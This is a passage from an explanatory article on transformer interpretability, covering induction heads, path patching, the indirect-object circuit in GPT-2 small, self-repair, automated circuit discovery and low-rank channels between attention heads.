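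Elhage and colleagues later found a mistake in their diagram of composition scores. To save time, their software had reordered the matrices in each product. Changing AB to BA preserves the nonzero eigenvalues but can change the Frobenius norm. The software had in effect measured how much an induction head's query uses the subspace that the previous-token head writes to, which identifies induction heads very well but hides other kinds of composition. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the model is more complicated than the paper first suggested. The mistake affected only that diagram, so the results of the three tests still hold.

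### Induction heads in larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same heads in 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They could not multiply out the weights of models with MLP layers, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

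They proposed that such heads are responsible for most in-context learning, by which they mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. An improvement of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability. Induction heads formed in the same period, and neither change occurred in one-layer models.

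Predictions for individual words changed as expected. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This timing could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. They let each head mix the key at position j with the one before it:

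new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. This provides the shifted key without an earlier head. One-layer models then did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is weaker for large models, and the researchers rate it as "medium" and correlational. They had no full set of ablations for these models and had saved only about 15 snapshots of each during training. They also point out that the abrupt change might be the moment when a model first learns to compose layers, in which case induction heads would be only one of several mechanisms to appear then.

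Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy. One attended to the corresponding next word in another language when the text repeated a sentence in English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Induction heads may also use a different mechanism in GPT-2, which adds position vectors to the stream. There were signs that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes its position to the induction head, which then uses Q-composition to attend to the token after that copy.

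Anthropic has since found induction heads throughout Claude 3.5 Haiku. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that those in early layers mostly copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. One of them matches rhymes, so at the end of a line that finishes with "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream". Its QK circuit matches the "ee" sound, and its OV circuit copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Separating the head into two circuits therefore still helps, although the researchers had to describe the inputs and outputs with learned features instead of tokens.

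They also traced a case of K-composition that could not have been seen from the text alone. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from the "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The later head tends to link places that do not belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08.

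### An earlier count of paths

Researchers had already counted paths in ResNets, the image-recognition networks from which the transformer's residual stream comes. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, noted that data can pass through or skip each module, so a ResNet with n modules has 2ⁿ paths. Removing one module cuts off half of them. For most modules in a 54-module ResNet, this barely changed accuracy, whereas removing any layer of VGG, a conventional network with only one path, reduced accuracy to chance. With ten modules removed, which leaves about one path in a thousand, the ResNet still classified roughly 80 per cent of images correctly.

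Most paths go through about half the modules, but Veit and colleagues found that paths this long hardly matter for training. Almost all the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights, came through paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45 per cent of all paths. A network trained only on short paths had an error rate of 5.96 per cent, compared with 6.10 per cent for the full network.

However, these paths are not terms in a sum, because a ResNet's modules are nonlinear and what a module does to the output of an earlier one depends on everything else it receives. In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) show that a residual network splits exactly into 2ⁿ separate functions only if its blocks are linear. For other networks, they approximate each block with polynomials, which leaves a remainder that may not shrink to zero even as the order of the polynomials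 increases. The experiments of Veit and colleagues are still good evidence that ResNets tolerate damage, but they do not show that the network adds up independent paths. The sum is exact in an attention-only transformer if the attention patterns are held fixed and layer normalisation is ignored.

### Where the expansion stops

MLP layers cause the same problem in ordinary transformers. In the small example, the neuron receives 1 from the embedding, −2 from head 1 and 3 from head 2. It replaces negative totals with zero, so its output is 2. If it processed the three inputs separately, the outputs would be 1, 0 and 3, for a total of 4. There is no unique way to divide the actual output of 2 among the three sources. Freezing attention weights solves the problem for attention because the head still passes on whatever values it reads, but freezing a neuron's output stops it from passing on anything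 from earlier layers.

The expansion still works on either side of a neuron. Virtual weights show which tokens and heads feed into it, and if the neuron is in the last MLP layer, multiplying its write vector by the unembedding gives its effect on each logit. Elhage and colleagues found this hard to use because they could seldom tell what a neuron represented. MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many heads interact with them, so they estimated that analyzing attention alone could explain less than a third of a model.

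Even where the multiplication is exact, a large virtual weight may have no purpose. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) multiplied out an entire one-layer transformer, replacing its MLP with a set of more interpretable units and a correction for the difference. The original has 2.9 million parameters and the expanded version about 331 million weights. On the direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

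The proposed cause is superposition. Thousands of tokens share a stream of 256 dimensions, so a useful connection between one pair of tokens creates unwanted connections between others. Turner and colleagues could remove the 70 per cent of weights with the least effect on the output and make the model only 0.01 nats worse. But a weight's size was a poor predictor of whether it was among them, and nearly half of a random sample of all the weights seemed to help the model at least slightly. Even in this tiny model, that leaves tens of millions of useful weights to interpret.

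A deep model has too many paths to list, and paths through different layers are hard to compare because layer normalisation rescales what each layer reads by a different amount. One response is to follow only the paths that matter for a particular answer. In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) start with each component's share of a logit and divide it among the earlier components it read from. They repeat this back to the embeddings, dropping any path whose share becomes too small. In GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives something, the method found all three connections between heads that earlier researchers had identified, and correctly labelled each as running through queries, keys or values. The method needs only one run of the model and can trace paths through MLP layers, but doing so requires a rule for dividing up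 the output of a nonlinear component. The researchers compare six versions of their rules, and a path's share depends partly on which one they use.

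## How are circuits found and tested in a real language model?

Multiplying out the weights becomes impractical in a model with MLP layers and trillions of paths, so researchers find circuits in real language models mostly by experiment. They change something inside the model while it runs and measure how the answer changes.

### Changing one connection

A component's input is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, so a researcher can replace one term in one component's sum and leave the rest alone. This turns the model into a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from each component to every later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the input to a component v as

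input to v = Σ ( iᵤ zᵤ + (1 − iᵤ) zᵤ′ )

where the sum runs over all earlier components u. Here zᵤ is what u writes in the current run, zᵤ′ is what it writes on a different prompt, and iᵤ is 1 to keep the edge as it is or 0 to replace it. GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, has 32,491 edges, counting each head's queries, keys and values as separate inputs.

In the small example from earlier sections, the logit for "mat" is 4. Head 1 supplies 3 of this directly, and also lowers the neuron's input by 2. Suppose that head 1 writes nothing on some other prompt. Substituting that output along different edges gives:

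| Edges replaced | Logit for "mat" |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Head 1 to the output | 1 |
| Head 1 to the neuron | 5 |
| Both | 2 |

Replacing the head's whole output gives only the last row. The middle rows show that head 1 supports "mat" directly but also suppresses a neuron that supports it.

Activation patching replaces a component's whole output. Researchers pair each prompt with a "corrupted" version that has the same structure but a different answer, run the corrupted prompt, and save every component's output. They then run the original prompt with one component's output swapped for the saved one, let all later layers recompute, and record the change in a score, usually a logit difference.

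Path patching follows a single route. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to test whether a head h affects a later component r directly, without other heads in between:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again, with h's output from the corrupted run and every other head held at its original output. Save the input that r would now receive.
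3. Run the original prompt once more, give r the saved input, and let everything after r recompute.

The MLP layers recompute in step 2, so a "direct" path can still pass through them.

### Who gets the drink?

Wang and colleagues used this method to explain how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. To complete these sentences correctly, it is enough to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

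They worked backwards from the logits, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names, and arrived at 26 heads:

| Heads | Where they write | What they attend to | What their output does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 previous-token heads | The word after the first "John" | The first "John" | Marks that word as following "John" |
| 3 duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signals a repeated name and its position |
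| 4 induction heads | The second "John" | The word after the first "John" | Gives the same signal |
| 4 S-inhibition heads | The last word | The second "John" | Turns the name movers away from "John" |
| 3 name movers | The last word | "Mary" | Raises the logit for "Mary" |
| 2 negative name movers | The last word | "Mary" | Lowers the logit for "Mary" |
| 8 backup name movers | The last word | Mostly the names | Little, unless the name movers are missing |

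The name movers are in the tenth and eleventh layers and copy whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues tested the copying by passing names through these heads' OV matrices and the unembedding. The input name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

The next step was to explain why the name movers attend to "Mary". Patching the paths into their queries identified the four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John). When these heads carried information from the corrupted prompt, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads depended mainly on their values, which they read at the second "John", where the duplicate-token and induction heads had written their outputs.

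The circuit therefore uses all three kinds of composition. The previous-token heads feed the induction heads' keys, the induction and duplicate-token heads feed the S-inhibition heads' values, and the S-inhibition heads feed the name movers' queries. Wang and colleagues also looked for the query-based induction mechanism that Olsson and colleagues had suspected in GPT-2, but found no significant effect through the induction heads' queries on this task.

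The S-inhibition heads pass on both the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared. (Later researchers found that such signals fit in one or two dimensions of the stream.) Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from sentences where one signal was wrong. The results fit a simple formula:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 when the position signal is correct and −1 when it points to the other name. T is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both signals reversed, the logit for "John" was 3.16 higher than the logit for "Mary", a gap almost as large as the original one in favor of "Mary". This is good evidence that the heads mostly pass a pointer to a position, which would have been hard to show from attention patterns alone.

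### Three scores for a circuit

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. Setting outputs to zero had given noisy results, possibly because later components rely on a head's average output. They then scored the circuit on three criteria.

**Faithfulness** measures whether the circuit performs as well as the full model. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so it kept 87 per cent of it. But the test kept all the MLP layers in place, and the model cannot do the task if every MLP layer after the first is removed. The 87 per cent therefore measures the choice of heads, with most of the model's parameters left untouched.

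**Completeness** asks whether the circuit and the full model still agree after the same heads are missing from both. If F is the average logit difference, C the circuit, M the model and K the set of missing heads, the gap is

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

The gap was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the worst sets, one head at a time, the gap reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The full model evidently uses something that the circuit lacks. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them.

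**Minimality** means that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. With that set removed, each head contributed at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

Faithfulness is the easiest of these criteria to satisfy. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, was about as faithful as the full circuit, but it failed the completeness test even on random sets.

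The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, it should make more mistakes when both names appear twice. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7 to 23 per cent, whereas an extra mention of John lowered it to 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

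### When the model makes up for a missing part

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that removing all three name movers, the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent. Other heads, called backup name movers, had begun to copy "Mary", and the negative name movers opposed it less, with one even beginning to support it.

They suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), named after the monster that grows new heads, showed that dropout is not necessary by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without it.

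"The Hydra Effect" compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 prompts about facts. The direct effect is the layer's share of the answer's logit, as in direct logit attribution. The total effect is the change in the logit after ablation, here by substituting the layer's output on other prompts. In most layers, ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct share, although it should have lowered it by at least that much because it also disrupts later layers. When an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, and late MLP layers that normally reduce the leading answer's logit reduced it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

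Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads, mostly in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Ablating a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

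Part of this repair comes from the final layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides everything else by a smaller number. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation, and no other component changes its output, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

In an invented example, the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, even though the outputs of later components have not changed. Using a rough measure, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.

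Another part comes from erasure. If a later neuron normally cancels 70 per cent of what a head writes, removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the logit falls by only 30 per cent of the head's direct effect. A few neurons often do much of the erasing. In one test on Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least a tenth of a head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of cases.

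It is unclear why models repair themselves when heads are removed, since heads are not removed in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers refine the current prediction, so a later head does a job if no earlier head has done it. But they report, from informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired.

Because of self-repair, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. A researcher who relied only on ablation would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter. Rushing and Nanda think most circuit searches still work, because a few components matter far more than the rest and stand out even after partial repair. Searches are more likely to misjudge borderline components. Rushing and Nanda recommend path patching and advise against replacing outputs with zeros, the kind of ablation that changes the size of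 the stream most.

### The same task in a tiny model

Researchers have since studied the indirect object identification task in other networks, including the recurrent network Mamba in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024). Adhikari (2025) asked how small a transformer can be and still solve the task in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*.

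Adhikari reduced the sentences to sequences such as "John Mary Mary", where the answer is "John", and trained models only on these sequences. The models had no MLP layers or layer normalisation, and their residual streams had eight dimensions. A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about a half, while a one-layer model with two heads was always right.

Splitting the final stream into each head's contribution explains how. If c and w are the directions for the correct and the wrong name, the first head writes roughly c + w and the second roughly c − w. Their sum is

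(c + w) + (c − w) = 2c

so the wrong name cancels. The division is not perfectly clean, since the second head also writes a little along c + w. Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, and there the second head used the first one's output mainly through its queries and keys.

Adhikari argues that circuits in large models may be overly complex because those models must handle many tasks at once. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it. The tiny model handles six names in fixed positions, and its training data contains all 60 possible sequences, so no input is new. GPT-2 small has to find the names in varied sentences. The experiment still shows that the core of the task doesn't require a chain of heads across several layers, so GPT-2's circuit is only one way to do it.

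### Automating the search

Finding a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it tests the incoming edges one at a time by replacing each edge's value with its value from the corrupted prompt. It permanently deletes the edge if this moves the predictions further from the full model's by less than a chosen threshold.

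ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges when tested on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 17. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But the results depended heavily on the threshold, the score and the choice of corrupted prompts. On the indirect-object task, ACDC tended to miss the negative name movers, because deleting a component that makes the right answer less likely does not hurt a score based on that answer.

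ACDC tests edges one at a time, which is slow in a large model. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates the effect of every edge at once:

estimated effect = (zᵤ′ − zᵤ) · g

where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the input of the receiving component. This needs only two forward runs and one backward run for each pair of prompts. In the small example, removing the edge from head 1 to the neuron raises the neuron's input by 2, and each unit of input adds ½ to the logit for "mat", so the estimate is +1. That matches the table above.

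The estimate fails when the gradient is misleading. Suppose head 1 lowered the neuron's input by 6 instead of 2. The total would be −2, so the neuron would be off. A slight change would then have no effect, so the estimate would be zero. But removing the edge would turn the neuron on and add 2 to the logit. Hanna and colleagues reduce this problem with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, usually five.

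Syed and colleagues found that their estimates matched true patching poorly on one task, explaining only 27 per cent of the variance. Yet averaged over three tasks, their method recovered manually identified circuits better than ACDC did. They recommend using their method first to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

Hand-made circuits contain mistakes too, though, so agreement with them is a doubtful standard. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from the original method and from EAP-IG both shared most of their components with known circuits, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. They conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness directly.

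### Does a circuit belong to its task?

A faithful circuit could still reveal little about a task if the same components are necessary for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks, which included addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and science questions.

For every prompt, the researchers ranked the model's components with EAP-IG and kept the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the components, and again with single MLP neurons. They repeated both analyses with a second attribution method, RelP.

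They measured consistency as the fraction of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. They measured specificity as the drop in accuracy from setting a task's own circuit to zero, minus the average drop from removing the other five tasks' circuits instead.

| | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, EAP-IG (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, RelP (median) | 78.4% | 4.5% |
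| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their task, since removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits varied greatly from prompt to prompt, but they were specific to their task except in the indirect-object task, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same overall pattern when they replaced outputs with averages instead of zeros.

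MLP layers explain much of the overlap between circuits. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. In the two Gemma models, MLP layers made up more than 93 per cent of these circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP layers, and a circuit containing the top 10 per cent of components has about 23. Circuits made almost entirely of MLP layers must therefore overlap, whatever the task.

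These results weaken a common argument. Researchers often show that removing a circuit harms a task more than removing random components does, and conclude that the circuit explains the task. Most of the circuits of heads and MLP layers passed that test, but removing them did similar damage to unrelated tasks. The evidence would be stronger if researchers also compared the damage with that from removing other tasks' circuits. The results do not refute the circuit that Wang and colleagues found, which contains no MLP layers and specifies where in the sentence each head acts.

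Shared components are also weak evidence of a shared algorithm. Earlier researchers found that 78 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 medium's indirect-object circuit also served a task about coloured objects, and took this as a sign that the model solves the two tasks in similar ways. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions. The overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had only 23 per cent of their combined heads and MLP layers in common, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had 56 per cent in common.

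Li and Subramani chose components rather than edges and removed each one entirely, so their experiment would not detect whether two tasks connect the same heads and MLP layers differently. Testing that would require replacing individual edges and checking whether the damage is confined to one task.

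## How few dimensions do layers use to communicate?

An edge in a circuit shows that one component affects another, but not how much passes between them. GPT-2 small's stream has 768 dimensions, and a connection between two heads could use dozens of them or only one. Three claims about this are easy to confuse:

- A head's matrices have rank at most 64 in GPT-2 small, because the head reduces everything it reads to 64 numbers. This follows from the architecture.
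- A given pair of heads may use only one or two of those 64 directions. Researchers have found this for some pairs.
- The network as a whole may pass on small disturbances mainly along a few directions. The evidence for this comes from a 2026 study of larger models.

None of these implies either of the others.

### A crowded stream

Elhage and colleagues calculated that the middle of a 50-layer model has a hundred neurons for every stream dimension before it and another hundred after it. This shortage of room is a general reason to expect connections between layers to use few dimensions. Attention adds to the crowding, since one layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads with 64 dimensions each, enough to fill all 768 dimensions of the stream.

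Elhage and colleagues found that in large models, the embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, so the other layers can use the rest. But these extra dimensions are far too few to make up for a hundredfold shortage.

Under superposition, signals would interfere less if each used only one or two directions. A single neuron works this way, since it reads from one direction and writes to one. For attention heads, the bandwidth argument makes narrow connections likely, but it doesn't establish which connections are narrow or how narrow they are.

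### Splitting a head into single directions

The usual tool for finding out is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. For a head's OV matrix M, it gives

M = s₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + s₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄ u₆₄ v₆₄ᵀ

Each piece measures how much of the stream lies along v, multiplies that amount by s, and writes the result along u. The v's are perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The numbers s, called singular values, are ordered from largest to smallest.

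Suppose a head has two pieces. One reads the first coordinate and writes three times its value to the second. The other reads the third coordinate and writes half its value to the fourth. If the stream is (2, 5, 4, 1), the pieces write (0, 6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2), and the head outputs their sum.

The same decomposition splits a QK matrix into pieces. Each piece multiplies the amount of one direction at the current position by the amount of another direction at the earlier position, and adds the result to the attention score.

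Any matrix has an SVD, even a random one, so the existence of the pieces proves nothing about how a model works. If two singular values are equal, their directions are also partly arbitrary. There is some evidence that the pieces are meaningful in trained models. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) report separate computations in different singular directions of the same head or MLP, and *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) argues for the alignment in its title.

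### One or two directions between heads

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for narrow channels in GPT-2 small. They started from three connections that earlier circuit studies had established, one for each kind of composition.

At first they used the composition score on whole matrices, but the results were mostly noise. Heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. They then split the earlier head into its 64 pieces and scored each piece separately.

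| Connection | Composition | Pieces that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token head to S-inhibition heads | Value | Two |
| S-inhibition heads to a name mover | Query | One in each S-inhibition head |
| Previous-token head to an induction head | Key | None |

In one S-inhibition head, the best piece scored five standard deviations above that head's average. (These are the heads that turn the name movers away from the repeated name, "John", in the indirect-object task.)

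To check that the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues zeroed one singular value at a time. They measured inhibition as the name mover's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Removing the best-scoring piece generally reduced inhibition by 7 to 14 per cent, though it had little effect in one of the four S-inhibition heads. That is a large drop for removing one of a head's 64 pieces while leaving the other three heads intact.

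They also kept only the best-scoring piece in each S-inhibition head and removed the other 63. Inhibition fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept the piece with the largest singular value, inhibition fell to 0.04, so the channel is not just the direction in which a head writes most strongly. Removing the other pieces still eliminated more than half of the inhibition, so one direction per head does not account for all of it.

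To find out what the channel carries, the researchers also replaced an S-inhibition head's whole output with a vector along the channel and varied its length and sign. At one end of the range, the name mover avoided the first name in the sentence, and at the other end it avoided the second, whichever name was the correct answer. The researchers had chosen the vector themselves, so it could not have carried information about the names. This fits the earlier finding that these heads mostly send a pointer to a position.

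### Running out of room in a list

A channel this narrow should have limited capacity. Merullo and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-2 small a list of objects to buy, followed by a second list with the same objects in a different order and the last one missing. The model had to supply the missing object. They wrote 250 prompts for each length from 3 to 20 objects.

With more than two objects, varying one channel mostly moved the name mover's attention between the first and last items. Varying three channels together gave much finer control. Each position in the list had its own region of this three-dimensional space, where the name mover attended most to the item in that position. The regions became narrower as the list grew, and broke up at around nine or ten items.

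They then set the three values to suit the position of the correct answer. Accuracy rose from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. With eight, it reached about 51 per cent, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. Setting the values this way requires knowing where the answer is, so it is not a way to make the model better at the task. But it shows that the name mover can often retrieve an item the model normally misses, if the channel contains the right signal.

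The limit may differ in other models. Models with up to 6.9 billion parameters also did worse on longer lists, but their accuracy fell more slowly. Merullo and colleagues did not establish whether these models use the same mechanism, but they found a similar one-dimensional channel in Pythia-160m, a small model from another family.

### Why the score for whole matrices hides a narrow channel

A formula from Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, explains why splitting the heads helped so much. (This is not the Wang who led the indirect-object study.) The square of the composition score C is a weighted average:

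C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

Here pₖ is the share of the reader's squared weight in its k-th direction, qₗ is the same for the writer's l-th direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between these two directions. For randomly oriented matrices, C² averages 1/d, where d is the width of the stream. In GPT-2 small that is 1/768, or about 0.0013.

Suppose a reader and a writer each have 64 equally strong directions. This gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, each with a weight of 1/4,096. If one pair matches perfectly and the rest are random, the match adds only about 0.0002 to the average. If the writer has only the matching direction, the weight of the match rises to 1/64.

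| | C² | Compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.0013 | 1 |
| One perfect match, whole matrices | 0.0015 | 1.2 times |
| The same match, with the writer's direction isolated | 0.0156 | 12 times |

Isolating directions has the opposite weakness, because no single piece stands out when a connection is spread evenly over many directions. This may be why Merullo and colleagues found no outlier for the previous-token and induction heads. A signal that chooses between two names needs only one direction, but an induction head has to match any token in the vocabulary with an earlier copy of itself, which probably takes many.

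### A map of every connection

Wang nevertheless applied the score to whole matrices, across an entire model at once. The resulting "communication map" covers every possible connection between heads, neurons, embeddings and the unembedding, of which GPT-2 small has 633 million. Wang rearranged the calculation around the heads' 64 dimensions to avoid multiplying the full matrices, so the map takes 15 seconds to compute on a consumer graphics card. The study covers seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

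To decide whether a score is unusual, Wang compares it with a null distribution, the range of scores that chance alone would produce. Imagine rotating the writer's directions at random while keeping its singular values. The average C² is exactly 1/d, whatever the singular values are. The spread around that average does depend on them, and Wang has a formula for it. Each pair of heads therefore gets its own standardised score:

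z = (C² − 1/d) / standard deviation of C²

Before training, only 2 to 3 per cent of head pairs lie more than two standard deviations above chance, and about as many lie below. In the trained GPT-2 small, the great majority are outside that range:

| Composition | Above chance | Below chance |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% | 34% |
| Query | 61% | 27% |
| Value | 25% | 65% |

Across the seven models, 70 to 89 per cent of head pairs have scores far from chance. A score below chance means the later head largely reads directions in which the earlier one writes little. Training produces this separation as well as the connections between heads. In two Pythia models with saved training snapshots, high scores appeared within the first thousand steps, while most of the low ones developed later. Wang does not know why low scores are so common for value composition.

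Some neurons also connect more closely than chance can explain. If directions were random, the best match among GPT-2 small's 623 million possible neuron-to-neuron connections would have a cosine of about 0.22. The trained model has 2,066 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5. On ordinary text, the activations of neurons in such pairs had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

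### Why the noisy score works here

The idealised example above helps to explain how Wang could get useful results from a score that Merullo and colleagues found too noisy. In that example, Wang's formula gives C² a standard deviation of 0.000026. The rise from 0.0013 to 0.0015 is therefore nearly eight standard deviations, so random variation is too small to hide the channel. The channel is hard to find because training moves most pairs away from chance, which makes a pair with a known function hard to pick out from thousands of other unusual ones.

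To select connections, Wang therefore compares each pair of heads only with pairs that have the same kind of composition and are the same number of layers apart, rather than with chance. The comparison uses medians so that a few very high scores do not distort the standard. In GPT-2 small, this leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between heads. Wang also folds the fixed parts of layer normalisation into the weights before scoring.

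The two studies also had different targets. Wang's method succeeds most clearly on induction, where the known previous-token head has the highest key-composition score of any head for each of the five induction heads. Merullo and colleagues found no dominant direction in this kind of connection. The results are compatible if the connection is broad, because a score for whole matrices adds up many moderate matches. They do not show that Wang's method would have found the narrow channel from the S-inhibition heads to the name mover.

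### Removing a community of heads

Wang next used a standard algorithm to group GPT-2 small's heads into communities, with many selected connections inside each group and fewer between groups. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads and two of the three name movers.

To test it, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The normal model's loss is 12.4 nats lower on the copy than on the original. Wang then froze each head in the community at its average output and measured how much of this advantage disappeared. The controls were random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

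| Heads frozen | Copying lost | Random sets (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| The previous-token head | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| The previous-token head and the other 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| All 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Comparing 94.7 with 1.9 per cent overstates the map's success, because Wang chose this community for its induction heads. The 72.9 per cent for the other 25 heads is better evidence that the map found something new. Most of that effect appears only when the previous-token head and the other 24 are frozen together, as one would expect if some of the 24 can replace it. The effect of freezing the 24 alone is less remarkable, because freezing one of their random control sets destroyed 36 per cent of copying.

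GPT-2 medium shows even more redundancy. Freezing its five main induction heads removed only 4.7 per cent of copying, while freezing the whole community of 47 heads removed 93.4 per cent. In larger models the communities become too big to be informative; the one in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads.

### Two dimensions that copying needs

Wang also looked for directions that matter to the whole network. The method pools the read and write directions of all the heads, together with the embeddings and the unembedding, and finds the ten directions that they share most. It then selects the two of these that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens. Wang reasons that induction depends on position because it copies whatever came after an earlier token.

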